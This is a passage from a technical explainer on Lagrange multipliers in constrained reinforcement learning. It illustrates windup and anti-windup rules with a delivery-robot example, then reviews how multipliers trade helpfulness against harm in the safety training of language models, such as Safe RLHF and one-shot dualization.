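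All these additions change how to read a log of λ. Suppose the running total contributes 6 to λ, K_P is 2 and the current excess is 0.2. The logged λ is 6.4, but 0.4 of it is only a reaction to the latest violations. With a squared penalty, the logged λ is too low instead. Dai and colleagues show that the effective weight on the constraint is λ plus the penalty strength times the excess. If λ is 5, the strength is 10 and the excess is 0.1, the effective weight is 6 while the log shows 5.

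#### Estimating and predicting disturbances

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* starts from the fact that the policy keeps changing while λ is being adjusted to control it. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything that shifts the level of violations, including noise and policy changes, as a single disturbance. An observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the update to λ compensates for it. PID control is a special case of this method.

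The method also tightens the budget gradually. If violations stay at 2 per trip, the budget is 0.5 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the temporary target is about 1.6 after 10 units of training time, 0.8 after 30 and 0.56 after 50. Gradual tightening keeps a large early excess from driving λ too high, but by design it allows violations early on. That is harmless in a simulator but much harder to defend if the robot is learning among real pedestrians.

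The best reported results are 74% fewer violations during training, violations that are 89% smaller, and average costs that are 67% lower. The gains vary widely. With PPO on a racing-car task, costs exceeded the limit 81% of the time under dual ascent, 72% under PID and 47% under ADRC. With TD3, another learning algorithm, the figures for the same task were 75%, 73% and 71%. The PPO results also varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. When finished PPO policies were tested on a swimming task, those trained with ADRC had a violation rate of 14%, compared with 28% for PID, and their reward was only slightly lower, at 29.4 compared with 30.1.

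Another approach is to choose λ by looking ahead. In *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulate the next 20 policy updates under different sequences of multipliers. They pick the sequence with the smallest predicted violations, apply its first λ and repeat the calculation. They tested this method on two small control problems, one of which was balancing a pole on a cart. The set of starting points from which the trained policy stayed safe was up to 7.2% larger than with PID, at a similar average reward.

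The proof that this method leads to the correct solution assumes that violations fall smoothly and steadily as λ rises. The delivery robot does not meet this assumption, since it commits one violation per trip for any λ between 3 and 6 and none above 6. The method may well work on less tidy problems, but two small tasks are not much evidence that it does.

### Guarantees for the last policy

The usual convergence results for dual ascent concern an average over training, but the policy that people encounter is normally the last one. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) aim to prove convergence of the last policy for language models. They show that ordinary updates spiral outwards on problems with the same structure as the two-route robot. If the robot adjusts both p and λ with a step size of 0.1,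 each update enlarges the swing by about 0.5%, so the swing doubles roughly every 140 updates until p reaches 0 or 1.

One remedy is an optimistic update, which extrapolates the latest trend. It replaces the current excess with twice the current excess minus the previous one. If the excess has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, an ordinary update uses 0.3 and an optimistic one uses 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, so λ rises more slowly even before violations fall to the budget. These corrected values add up to the running total of the excess plus the current excess, apart from a constant, so the correction affects λ much like the proportional term in PID control.

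Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and the last λ both approach their optimal values, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at every update. For neural networks, the guarantee leaves a residual error that depends on how accurate the updates are.

The proof relies on a penalty that is part of the language-model training objective but not the delivery robot's. It penalises moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and so makes one policy the single best choice at each λ. Suppose the robot's objective had such a penalty, with a weight of 0.05, and its reference policy took route B on 80% of trips and A on the rest. The equal mixture would then be the only best policy at λ = 6.07. This removes the tie, but a small part of λ now reflects the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, which has nothing to do with pedestrians.

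In a toy problem with two responses and a step size of 0.6, the ordinary method kept oscillating and the optimistic one converged. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, using large step sizes chosen to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. The experiment is a fair test of stability under harsh conditions, but it does not show how much the method gains at step sizes engineers would normally choose. The researchers also applied the correction only to λ, whereas the theorem covers a version that also corrects the policy updates.

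### Alternating on purpose

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the oscillation. If the policies visited during training meet the budget on average, then continuing to alternate between them after deployment will meet it too. Their method trains one policy that takes λ as an input and learns the best behaviour for every value of λ. After deployment, the policy's parameters stay fixed but λ keeps changing by the usual rule. The multiplier records how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements and triggers a change of behaviour when the shortfall grows too large.

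The method's long-run average provably meets every limit with probability one if some policy meets the limits with room to spare and the measured averages are unbiased. The average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible gap between a single step's cost and the budget. For the delivery robot, B is 1.5, so a step size of 1 guarantees a loss of reward of at most 1.125 per trip, and a step size of 0.1 reduces this to about 0.11. In a test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

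Training a policy for every λ in advance also removes a delay. In the example with two posts and a base, ordinary training had to relearn the right behaviour each time λ crossed its critical value. In one case, λ crossed it at about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. λ kept growing during this delay, which made the temporary violations larger.

A team could also save many checkpoints and draw one at random for each trip. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that this average policy has the same long-run guarantees, but that storing every set of parameters is impractical. The delivery robot, however, would need only two checkpoints. Averaging the parameters instead would not work, because a network with averaged parameters may not behave like a mixture of the originals.

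More recent work also adjusts multipliers after deployment. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that adapt to an unfamiliar task from their own history, without changing their parameters. After each episode, their method raises the multiplier λ if the agent exceeded its cost budget and lowers it if the agent stayed below. Average costs were lower than those of the same kind of agent without a multiplier in all five test environments, and final returns were lower in four. The method does not guarantee that the agent stays within budget, partly because it predicts only the immediate cost of each action.

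The method multiplies each action's probability by e^(−λ × predicted cost). If two actions start out equally likely and one has a predicted cost one unit higher, a λ of 2 makes it about one-seventh as likely as the other. The multiplier therefore measures how strongly predicted harm shifts the agent away from its trained habits. It is not a price in units of reward, because the shift is the same whatever reward is at stake.

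Deliberate alternation satisfies a budget on averages, but how the average comes about matters a great deal to pedestrians. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips a day from Monday to Saturday and updates λ every night. It might settle into a cycle of forcing 100 people aside every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and nobody on the other days. Someone who walks that way only on Mondays would never benefit from the rule, and an inspector who came only on Tuesdays would never see anyone forced aside.

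If the robot instead chose between A and B at random on each trip, everyone would face the same 50% risk, and the number of people forced aside each day would usually be between 40 and 60. Updating λ after every trip would make that number exactly 50. Frequent alternation can spread the harm more evenly over time than a lottery, but a pedestrian who always meets the robot on every second trip would still be worse off. The update interval therefore helps determine who bears the violations. In tasks where actions have delayed effects, very frequent updates can also bias the measurements, which weakens the guarantee.

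The running total can also enforce a stricter rule. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares its own method, which keeps the penalty bounded, with an earlier one by Sootla and colleagues that makes the penalty infinite once the agent has used up its budget. The earlier method is meant to keep every run within the limit, so an agent cannot make up for exceeding it in one run by staying well below it in another.

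## Multiplier windup: prices that record past violations

Control engineers call it windup when a running total of errors keeps growing while the system cannot respond to it. Suppose a heater is at full power in a cold room. The controller keeps adding up the shortfall in temperature, although a larger total cannot produce more heat. When the room reaches the target, the total is so large that the heater stays on, and the room overheats until errors in the other direction cancel the total.

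Dual ascent keeps a running total of how far violations have been above or below the limit, so λ can wind up. This happens when the agent cannot yet comply, when it complies for so long that an unrestricted λ falls below zero, or when small samples make the violation counts noisy. In each case, λ reflects earlier training rather than how much reward the agent could now gain from a violation.

### An agent that cannot yet comply

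Suppose the delivery robot has not yet learned to find routes A and B, so it takes route C on every trip for the first 20 updates, whatever the value of λ. The budget is 0.5, the step size is 1 and λ starts at zero. Each update adds 1.5, so λ reaches 30, five times the shadow price of 6. The robot then learns the other routes. It takes route A, which is best at any λ above 6, and each update lowers λ by only 0.5. λ falls back to 6 only after 48 updates of full compliance, during which the robot earns 10 per trip when its budget would have allowed 13.

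Over all 68 updates, the robot averages 0.59 violations per trip, close to the budget, because the long period of compliance offsets the early excess. This offset would have some value if the robot had been learning among real pedestrians. But the robot gives up reward to compensate for early violations that harmed nobody, because they happened in a simulator.

λ falls slowly because the unused part of a budget can never be larger than the budget itself. The most that λ can fall in one update is ηd, while the excess that raises it can be much larger. At a budget of 0.5, three compliant updates undo one update at two violations per trip. At a budget of 0.01, it takes 199. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, describe the same pattern in safe reinforcement learning, where the running total usually grows quickly if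 the limit is very tight and the first policy is unsafe.

The simplest remedy is a cap:

λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)))

With a cap of 10, λ returns to 6 after only 8 compliant updates. A cap of 4 is too low, because when λ is 4, route B is worth 12 to the robot, route C 11 and route A 10. The robot therefore takes route B and commits twice as many violations as the budget allows. Since λ stays at the cap, the robot never switches routes.

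Capping the multiplier changes the optimization problem. If λ can take any value from 0 to λ_max, the lowest Lagrangian value for a given policy is J_R − λ_max·max(0, J_C − d). This is the one-sided penalty on the excess, which made the robot comply only when its weight was above 6. A cap below the shadow price therefore turns the budget back into a fixed penalty per unit of excess, and the designers may not notice.

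To choose a safe cap, engineers need an upper limit on the shadow price before they know the price itself. Any policy π that stays strictly below the budget provides one:

λ* ≤ (V(d) − J_R(π)) / (d − J_C(π))

This holds because V(d) equals the highest Lagrangian value at λ*, which is at least π's Lagrangian value there. V(d) is unknown before training, but any upper bound on the return can replace it. For the robot, the return can't exceed 19, and always taking route A earns 10 and leaves 0.5 of the budget unused, so the limit is (19 − 10) ÷ 0.5 = 18. A cap of 18 cannot push the robot over budget, and it shortens the recovery from 48 updates to 24.

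### Long compliance and noisy counts

A running total can also wind up in the other direction. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) describes how a plain running total keeps falling without limit when a constraint has room to spare, even though the multiplier should be zero. Suppose roadworks leave only route A open for 100 updates, and the training code stores λ without a floor, so λ falls from 0 to −50. Even if the code never applies a negative penalty, the stored value delays the response when the other routes reopen. If the robot then takes route C, each update adds 1.5 to λ, and 34 updates pass before any penalty applies.

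Projection, the max(0, ·) in the dual ascent rule, prevents this by keeping the stored λ at zero, so the penalty is already 1.5 after the first update. In PID control, engineers have to apply the same floor to the running total as well as to λ, or the total can fall below zero while the logged λ stays at zero.

Casti, Bastianello and colleagues (2023), in *A Control Theoretical Approach to Online Constrained Optimization*, treat a multiplier's floor at zero like a heater's limit at full power. They study problems whose goals and limits keep changing, so a constraint can be slack for a long time and then suddenly matter. Their basic algorithm handles requirements that must hold exactly, whose multipliers can be positive or negative. For limits that the system can stay below, they add an anti-windup mechanism from control engineering.

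Noise winds λ up more gradually. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of updating a multiplier from noisy counts. Adding the excess, whether positive or negative, lets λ fall again but also passes on random errors from rules that do not bind. Adding only positive excesses blocks much of that noise, but λ can never fall.

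Suppose the delivery robot keeps using an equal mixture of routes A and B regardless of λ, so it is always exactly on budget. With the earlier sampling error of about 0.05 per update, signed errors would largely cancel, and λ would typically move by about 1.6 over 1,000 updates. If only positive excesses counted, λ would rise by about 0.02 per update, or about 20 over the same period.

### Zero budgets and unattainable budgets

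At a budget of zero, no excess can be negative, so the ordinary update behaves like the positive-only one:

λ_k = λ_0 + η × the sum of all past values of J_C

This rule can never lower λ. Suppose a robot starts at λ = 0 with a step size of 1 and always picks the best route at the current price. It commits 2, 2, 1 and 1 violations per trip in the first four rounds, which raises λ to 6. From then on it takes route A, and λ stays at 6. The slow learner that spends its first 20 updates on route C reaches a λ of 40 and then also takes route A. The two robots now behave identically, but their multipliers differ by 34 because the slow learner's violations per trip, summed over its updates, came to 34 more. If the engineers had started λ at 100, it would have stayed at 100.

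All of these values are optimal, since any λ of 6 or more is optimal at a zero budget. The formula for a safe cap requires a policy strictly below the budget. No such policy exists here, so Slater's condition fails and the formula gives no upper limit. The training history determines which optimal value appears in the log. Designers would naturally choose a zero budget for a rule they consider absolute, so multipliers are least informative for the strictest rules.

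Many learning agents also keep trying random actions. If the robot takes route B on one trip in a hundred to explore, λ rises by 0.01 at every update and gains 100 over 10,000 updates. λ then mainly reflects how long the engineers trained the robot.

An oversized λ does no harm in a problem this small once the robot complies, but in a larger one it can outweigh the reward. If the code divides the objective by 1 + λ, a λ of 40 gives the reward a weight of 1/41, and the agent may be slow to find a better route that also complies.

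In theory, a very small positive budget gives λ a single correct value again, but λ may take a long time to reach it. With a budget of 0.01, the slow learner's λ climbs to 39.8 and needs 3,380 compliant updates to fall to 6. The test described earlier, retraining at a slightly looser budget, finds the correct value faster.

When the budget is unattainable, λ has no correct value. Suppose roadworks close route A, so the robot commits at least one violation on every trip, but the budget is still 0.5. The Lagrangian bound is now the larger of 16 − 0.5λ and 19 − 1.5λ, which falls without limit as λ grows, so no λ gives the lowest bound. Although the robot takes route B, the best it can do for pedestrians, λ still rises by 0.5 at every update. If λ was 6 when the road closed and the road reopens after 1,000 updates, λ will have reached 506. The robot will then avoid route B for another 1,000 updates.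 Engineers can recognise this case in a log when λ climbs steadily while violations stay level above the budget.

### Forgetting old violations

Zhang and colleagues replace the running total with a weighted average, which gradually forgets. If I is the average and w is a number between 0 and 1, the update is:

I ← I + w × (current excess − I)

The average cannot exceed the largest excess so far. With w = 0.1, 20 updates at an excess of 1.5 bring I to 1.32, whereas the running total would reach 30. 13 compliant updates then bring I below zero.

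But forgetting also removes the main advantage of a running total, its ability to hold λ steady when the excess is zero. An average of past excesses shrinks to zero once the agent is on budget. Suppose λ is 20 times this average, I. Keeping λ at 6 then requires I = 0.3, so the robot must exceed its budget by 0.3 violations per trip indefinitely.

The pseudocode in the same paper instead changes I only when the current excess is larger than I, so I can never fall and λ permanently reflects the worst period in training. The two versions have opposite faults, so it matters which one produced the reported results.

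Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. Ordinary PID control often broke the limit and earned erratic rewards. A controller that reacted only to the current excess earned little, while the weighted-average controller stayed within the limit and earned good rewards. All three agents also used a cautious exploration method, which picks the action with the lowest predicted cost from several candidates. This makes the comparison between controllers fair, but some of the compliance may come from the exploration method rather than from λ.

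### Tracking a projected multiplier

Two papers from 2026 arrive at practically the same anti-windup rule by different routes. Centorrino and colleagues derive it in continuous time from a standard technique in control engineering, in which the controller's limited output feeds back into its running total. Liu and colleagues derive a step-by-step version for noisy data. Both separate the stored value, here called m, from the penalty λ that the agent actually pays:

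λ = max(0, m + ρ(J_C − d))

m ← m + β(λ − m)

The strength ρ makes the penalty respond immediately to the current excess, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly m follows. While λ is positive, m changes by βρ times the excess, as in dual ascent with a step size of βρ. When the agent complies by a wide enough margin that λ reaches zero, m shrinks by a fixed fraction at every update. If m is zero and the agent complies, m stays at zero, so it cannot fall below zero.

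The rule helps less with a multiplier that has wound up far above its correct value. Suppose ρ is 10, β is 0.1 and the slow delivery robot has pushed m to 30. When the robot starts to comply, the excess is −0.5, so λ drops at once to 25. But m still falls by only 0.5 per update, so λ reaches 6 after 38 updates instead of 48. At a zero budget the rule does not help, because the excess is never negative and m never falls.

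A much larger ρ would lower λ faster, but Centorrino and colleagues found that too strong a response keeps driving the penalty to zero and slows convergence. In a simulated pricing game over ten periods, raising the setting that corresponds to ρ from 45 to 60 prevented the method from converging properly. They prove that the continuous version converges to the set of optimal solutions for convex problems, but the proof assumes a strictly feasible point, which a zero budget rules out. They also note that the stored value can differ from the true multiplier until the system settles.

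Liu and colleagues tested their version on three artificial optimisation tasks with noisy constraints. The table shows how often each method was within 0.05 of meeting its constraints late in training, and how much the stored multiplier moved in the linear task.

| Update rule | Linear task | Quadratic task | Nonconvex task | Movement of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the signed excess | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0023 |
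| Add positive excesses only | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0.0030 |
| Replace m with λ (β = 1) | 64% | 83% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Track λ gradually | 61% | 98% | 100% | 0.0035 |

Gradual tracking kept violations about as low as full replacement did, while its multiplier moved 100 to 200 times less across the three tasks. Its advantage over ordinary dual ascent (first row) probably comes from its immediate response to the current excess. It can't come from a steadier multiplier, because dual ascent had the steadiest multiplier of all in the linear task and still never came close to its limits. A flat λ in a training log is therefore weak evidence that λ has the right value.

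Averaging noisy counts before using them delays the response. When Liu and colleagues added such a filter under heavy noise, the share of acceptable results fell from 100% to 54% in the linear task and to 74% in the quadratic one. Neither their tests nor those of Centorrino and colleagues involved reinforcement learning, so we don't know how well the rule works for an agent that is still learning to comply.

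### A final model worse than its best checkpoint

In *Learning When to Act* (May 2026), Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues report a multiplier that failed late in training. They trained agents to balance unstable machines while acting as rarely as possible. One method handed control to a conventional controller whenever the machine was predicted to lean too far. The other, based on the learning algorithm DQN, replaced this hard override with a penalty of λ and adjusted λ by dual ascent.

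On an inverted pendulum, the penalty method's best checkpoint exceeded the safe angle of 8.6 degrees on 7.95% of steps, and its final model did so on 43.49%. Haroon and colleagues explain that λ failed to enforce the constraint across runs.

There were only three runs, and the standard deviation of the final figure was 48.55 percentage points. Each run must fall between 0% and 100%, so these numbers are possible only if one run was above 95% and the other two averaged about 16 or 17%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the collapse of a single agent.

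Windup is unlikely to be the direct cause. The code kept λ between zero and a cap, and a λ that is too high should make an agent too careful, at least if the agent can still learn. A cap below the shadow price or a failure of the learning algorithm would fit the result better. The delivery robot is an example of the first, since it stays on route B when λ cannot exceed 4.

Some other results point to the algorithm as the cause. DQN agents with the override but no multiplier also got worse late in training on two other machines. On one, a cart balancing a pole, the average time between actions fell from 0.308 to 0.150 seconds, and the override intervened on 11.6% of steps instead of 0.04%. Haroon and colleagues attribute such collapses to DQN because agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, did not collapse. SAC with a multiplier also had no violations, though on a different task with a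 simulated flying robot.

The override agents barely deteriorated on the pendulum itself, however, so the penalty method may have contributed to the collapse there. The value of λ in the failed run would narrow down the cause. If λ was well below its cap, it was rising too slowly. With the study's step size of 0.01, and violations measured as a share of steps, λ takes at least 101 updates to rise by 1. If λ was at its cap, either the cap was too low or the agent could no longer learn to comply however high λ was, and retraining with a higher cap would show which.

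## Multipliers in the safety training of language models

Chatbot developers face much the same problem as the delivery robot's designers. They want a language model to be helpful without writing anything harmful, and these aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Harm in text is harder to count than collisions, so engineers train a second neural network to predict what people would consider harmful. The multiplier then sets the exchange rate between two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm.

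### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues added a constraint to this procedure, and they said they were the first to do so. Their crowdworkers ranked each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each response, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations.

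The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), chosen so that:

P(people find y₁ more helpful than y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 means people are equally likely to choose either response. A difference of 1 corresponds to 73% choosing the first, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Scores on this scale are called log-odds. The cost model scores the harmfulness of each response, c(x, y), in the same way, and the safety labels set the zero point. The model learns to give unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost, so σ(c) estimates the probability that people would label the response unsafe.

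Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost over prompts and responses instead. The limit d was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. They updated the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

With a step size α of 0.01 and an excess of 2, λ rises from 1 to about 1.02. The update rule keeps λ positive without a floor, but it changes small multipliers slowly. At λ = 0.1, the same excess raises λ only to 0.1002, a change about 100 times smaller. After a long period of compliance, λ could therefore rise slowly when new violations occur.

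The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53% of the test prompts. After three rounds, the final model did so for 2.45%, and human evaluators also found it more helpful. The improvement wasn't due only to the multiplier, because from the second round onwards the researchers also attacked the model themselves and trained it on prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

### Staying close to a reference model

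RLHF normally includes the penalty described earlier for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses. Here π is the probability of a response under the new model, and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. For a fixed λ, training therefore maximises the average of r − λc, minus this penalty.

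To find the best policy, suppose the model shifts a little probability from one response to another. The average of r − λc changes by the difference between their net scores, and the penalty changes by β times the difference between their values of ln(π/π_ref). At the optimum these changes cancel for every pair of responses. This requires ln(π/π_ref) to equal (r − λc)/β plus a constant for each prompt, so:

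π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((r − λc)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is called exponential tilting, and it makes λ the exchange rate between r and c when two responses are compared. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give a harmful but helpful response, with r = 3 and c = 2, or a harmless one, with r = 1 and c = 0. The odds of the harmful response are then exp(2 − 2λ) to 1. At λ = 0 it is about 7.4 times as likely as the harmless one, at λ = 1 the odds are even, and at λ = 1.5 they are about 0.37 to 1.

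The multiplier λ determines which response has the better net score, and β determines how strongly the model favours that response. If β were 0.1, the odds of the harmful response at λ = 1.5 would be about 1 to 22,000. A tilted language model still has some chance of giving the harmful response at any finite λ, whereas the delivery robot stops forcing pedestrians aside altogether once λ exceeds 6.

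The shadow price now has two parts. If the average cost in the example may be at most 0.5, the model can give the harmful response a quarter of the time, which requires λ* = 1 + ln(3)/2, or about 1.55. The harmful response earns 2 more points of reward for 2 more points of cost, so lost helpfulness accounts for 1 of the 1.55. The other 0.55 comes from the penalty for moving away from the reference model's even odds. With β = 0.1, this part would be about 0.05.

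Safe RLHF departs from this formula by attaching half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ. Relative to r − λc, the penalty then has a weight of β(1 + λ)/2, so a higher λ also keeps the model closer to its reference. The weight is twice as large at λ = 3 as at λ = 1. Dai and colleagues also train the model to reproduce examples from its earlier training, so exponential tilting describes its behaviour only roughly.

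### Finding the multiplier before training

For the delivery robot, calculating the Lagrangian bound g(λ) meant finding the best route at each λ. For a language model, that would ordinarily mean a new training run for every λ. Exponential tilting avoids this, because the formula for the best policy can go straight into the Lagrangian:

g(λ) = λd + β × average over x of ln(average over y from π_ref of exp((r − λc)/β))

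*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this closed form to find λ* before any training. The right-hand side depends only on responses from the reference model and their scores. The slope of g is d minus the average cost of the tilted policy. An engineer can therefore collect responses once, weight each by exp((r − λc)/β), and raise λ if the weighted average cost is above d or lower it if the cost is below d. In the example with two responses, the weighted average cost is 1 at λ = 1 and falls to the limit of 0.5 at λ = 1.55. Since g is convex, the search cannot get stuck at a wrong value. The language model then needs only one training run, with λ fixed at λ*.

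The optimal multiplier is also unique under mild conditions. With one constraint, it is unique if some policy stays strictly within the limit and responses to the same prompt differ in cost. The delivery robot's frontier had corners where a range of multipliers was optimal, but the KL penalty smooths such corners.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the same Alpaca-7B model, using the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and predicted the safety improvement at each λ, defined as the drop in average cost from the reference model. They then trained a model at each λ.

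| λ | Predicted improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fell within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the models were slightly safer than predicted. This is good evidence that trained language models can come close to the theoretical optimum, at least as measured by the scores they trained on.

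The first row shows that a positive multiplier can still leave a model less safe than it was before training. Pressure to be helpful pushes the model towards harmful responses, and a λ below about a third is too small to offset it. We can also estimate the total loss of reward from this table by adding up the marginal exchange rates along the way. Going from an improvement of 0.09 to one of 5.39 should lower the reward, including the KL penalty, by about 4.5 points. The average loss is then about 0.86 per point of safety, less than half the final marginal rate of 2.

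The estimate of λ* stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too high with fewer than 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict limits. This is probably because small samples miss rare responses that are both safe and helpful, so safety appears to reduce helpfulness more than it does.

### Choosing among finished responses

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply a multiplier without changing the language model. For each prompt, the model writes 20 responses and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. They find λ from the closed-form dual, using 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, and call it a shadow price for harmfulness. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model.

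| Limit on average cost | λ* | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

At a limit of −3 the constraint does not bind, so the multiplier is zero. At −5 no λ is high enough to satisfy the constraint. Between the limits of −4.25 and −4.5, the multiplier rises tenfold because the model has almost no safer responses left. The theory predicts this, since the average cost of a tilted policy falls at a rate of Var(c)/β as λ rises, where Var(c) is the variance in cost among responses to the same prompt. Once the policy chooses only the safest responses, their costs hardly differ. The average cost falls by about 1.2 per unit of λ as λ rises from 0.07 to 0.27, but by only about 0.009 per unit as λ rises from 1.66 to 17.37.

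The reported multipliers are probably somewhat above the true shadow prices. By complementary slackness, a cost with a positive multiplier should equal its limit, but most of the achieved costs are about 0.13 below their limits. Chittepu and colleagues chose λ cautiously by resampling their data 10,000 times and taking the 97.5th percentile of the estimates. Their selection rule also differs slightly from the theory, because it always returns the top-scoring response instead of sampling responses according to their tilted probabilities. Judging by the costs achieved, a λ of about 1 would have been enough for the limit of −4.25.

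The multiplier was 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for another small model, Qwen-2.5-3B. The limits also differed, at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, because Llama's responses already had a low average cost before any selection. So the larger multiplier does not mean that the Qwen system gives three times as much weight to harm.

When scored by the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, the calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, although Safe RLHF itself did better. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same responses hardly changed with λ, even when λ was zero. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores. A judge that merges the two qualities would miss a tradeoff between them, but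 it remains unclear how much of the measured reduction in harm a person would notice.

### Fixed and adaptive multipliers

Dai and colleagues compared their adaptive λ with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's responses beat those of the original Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but fell short of the adaptive method. Dai and colleagues also plot λ alongside the average cost during the first round and explain that λ shrinks once the model meets its limit, which keeps training from sacrificing helpfulness for unnecessary extra safety.

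In theory, training with the weight fixed at λ* should produce the same policy as the constraint, because the KL penalty leaves exactly one optimal policy. The delivery robot needed a limit because many policies were optimal at λ*. The advantage of an adaptive λ must therefore come from finding a better value, from the path that training takes, or from other differences between the methods, such as the changing strength of the KL penalty.

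The seven weights were also far apart. Only one fell between 0.5 and 1.25, yet raising λ across that range improves safety by 3.3 points in Huang and colleagues' results, which use the same first-round scores. When Huang and colleagues calculated λ in advance and kept it fixed, GPT-4 judged their models the safest at any given level of helpfulness among the methods they compared, including the first-round Safe RLHF model. The two studies also used different training algorithms, so neither settles the question. But a fixed multiplier is a serious option when engineers calculate it instead of guessing. Training with one took only about 15 hours on a single graphics processor.

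Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, tested both kinds of multiplier. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the tilting formula in reverse, inferring the reward from how far the model has moved from its reference. With a multiplier, the same rearrangement gives the cost:

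c = (r − β ln(π/π_ref))/λ + a constant for each prompt

Du and colleagues first train a model on comparisons of helpfulness to obtain r. They then train a second model so that the costs implied by this formula match people's comparisons of harmfulness. This method requires two trained models, whereas Safe RLHF requires three: a reward model, a cost model and the final language model.

The experiments included versions with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an adaptive version that started from the finished λ = 2 model. All of these outscored the other methods on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, the adaptive version clearly improved on the model it started from, with less than an hour of extra training. This result favours adapting λ, but the adaptive version also had the extra training and the help of a separate cost model. The final Safe RLHF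 model still scored better than both the fixed and adaptive versions.

For their convergence proof, Du and colleagues assume that they already know a safe cap of the kind described earlier, and they let λ rise to at most twice that cap. In practice, they tune the cap by experiment. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds rather than to the final policy.

### Prices between two log-odds scales

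In all these methods, λ is an exchange rate between two log-odds scales. At λ = 1.5, one more point of cost multiplies the odds that people label a response unsafe by about 2.7. To compensate, the response needs 1.5 more points of reward, which multiplies its odds of winning a helpfulness comparison by about 4.5. The multiplier therefore relates two predictions about human judgements, neither of which measures how many people a response would harm or how badly.

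The scales also depend on how consistently people judge. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. If 73% of people consider one response more harmful than another, the two differ in cost by 1. If clearer instructions raised that share to 88%, the difference would be 2. If all cost differences doubled like this, half the multiplier would produce the same behaviour, although the responses would be no more harmful.

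The trade-off that a given λ represents also depends on how engineers train the score models. In the second and third rounds, but not the first, Dai and colleagues added a term that shrinks large scores. They also collected new comparisons in each round. A λ of 1 in the first round may therefore represent a different trade-off from a λ of 1 in the third.

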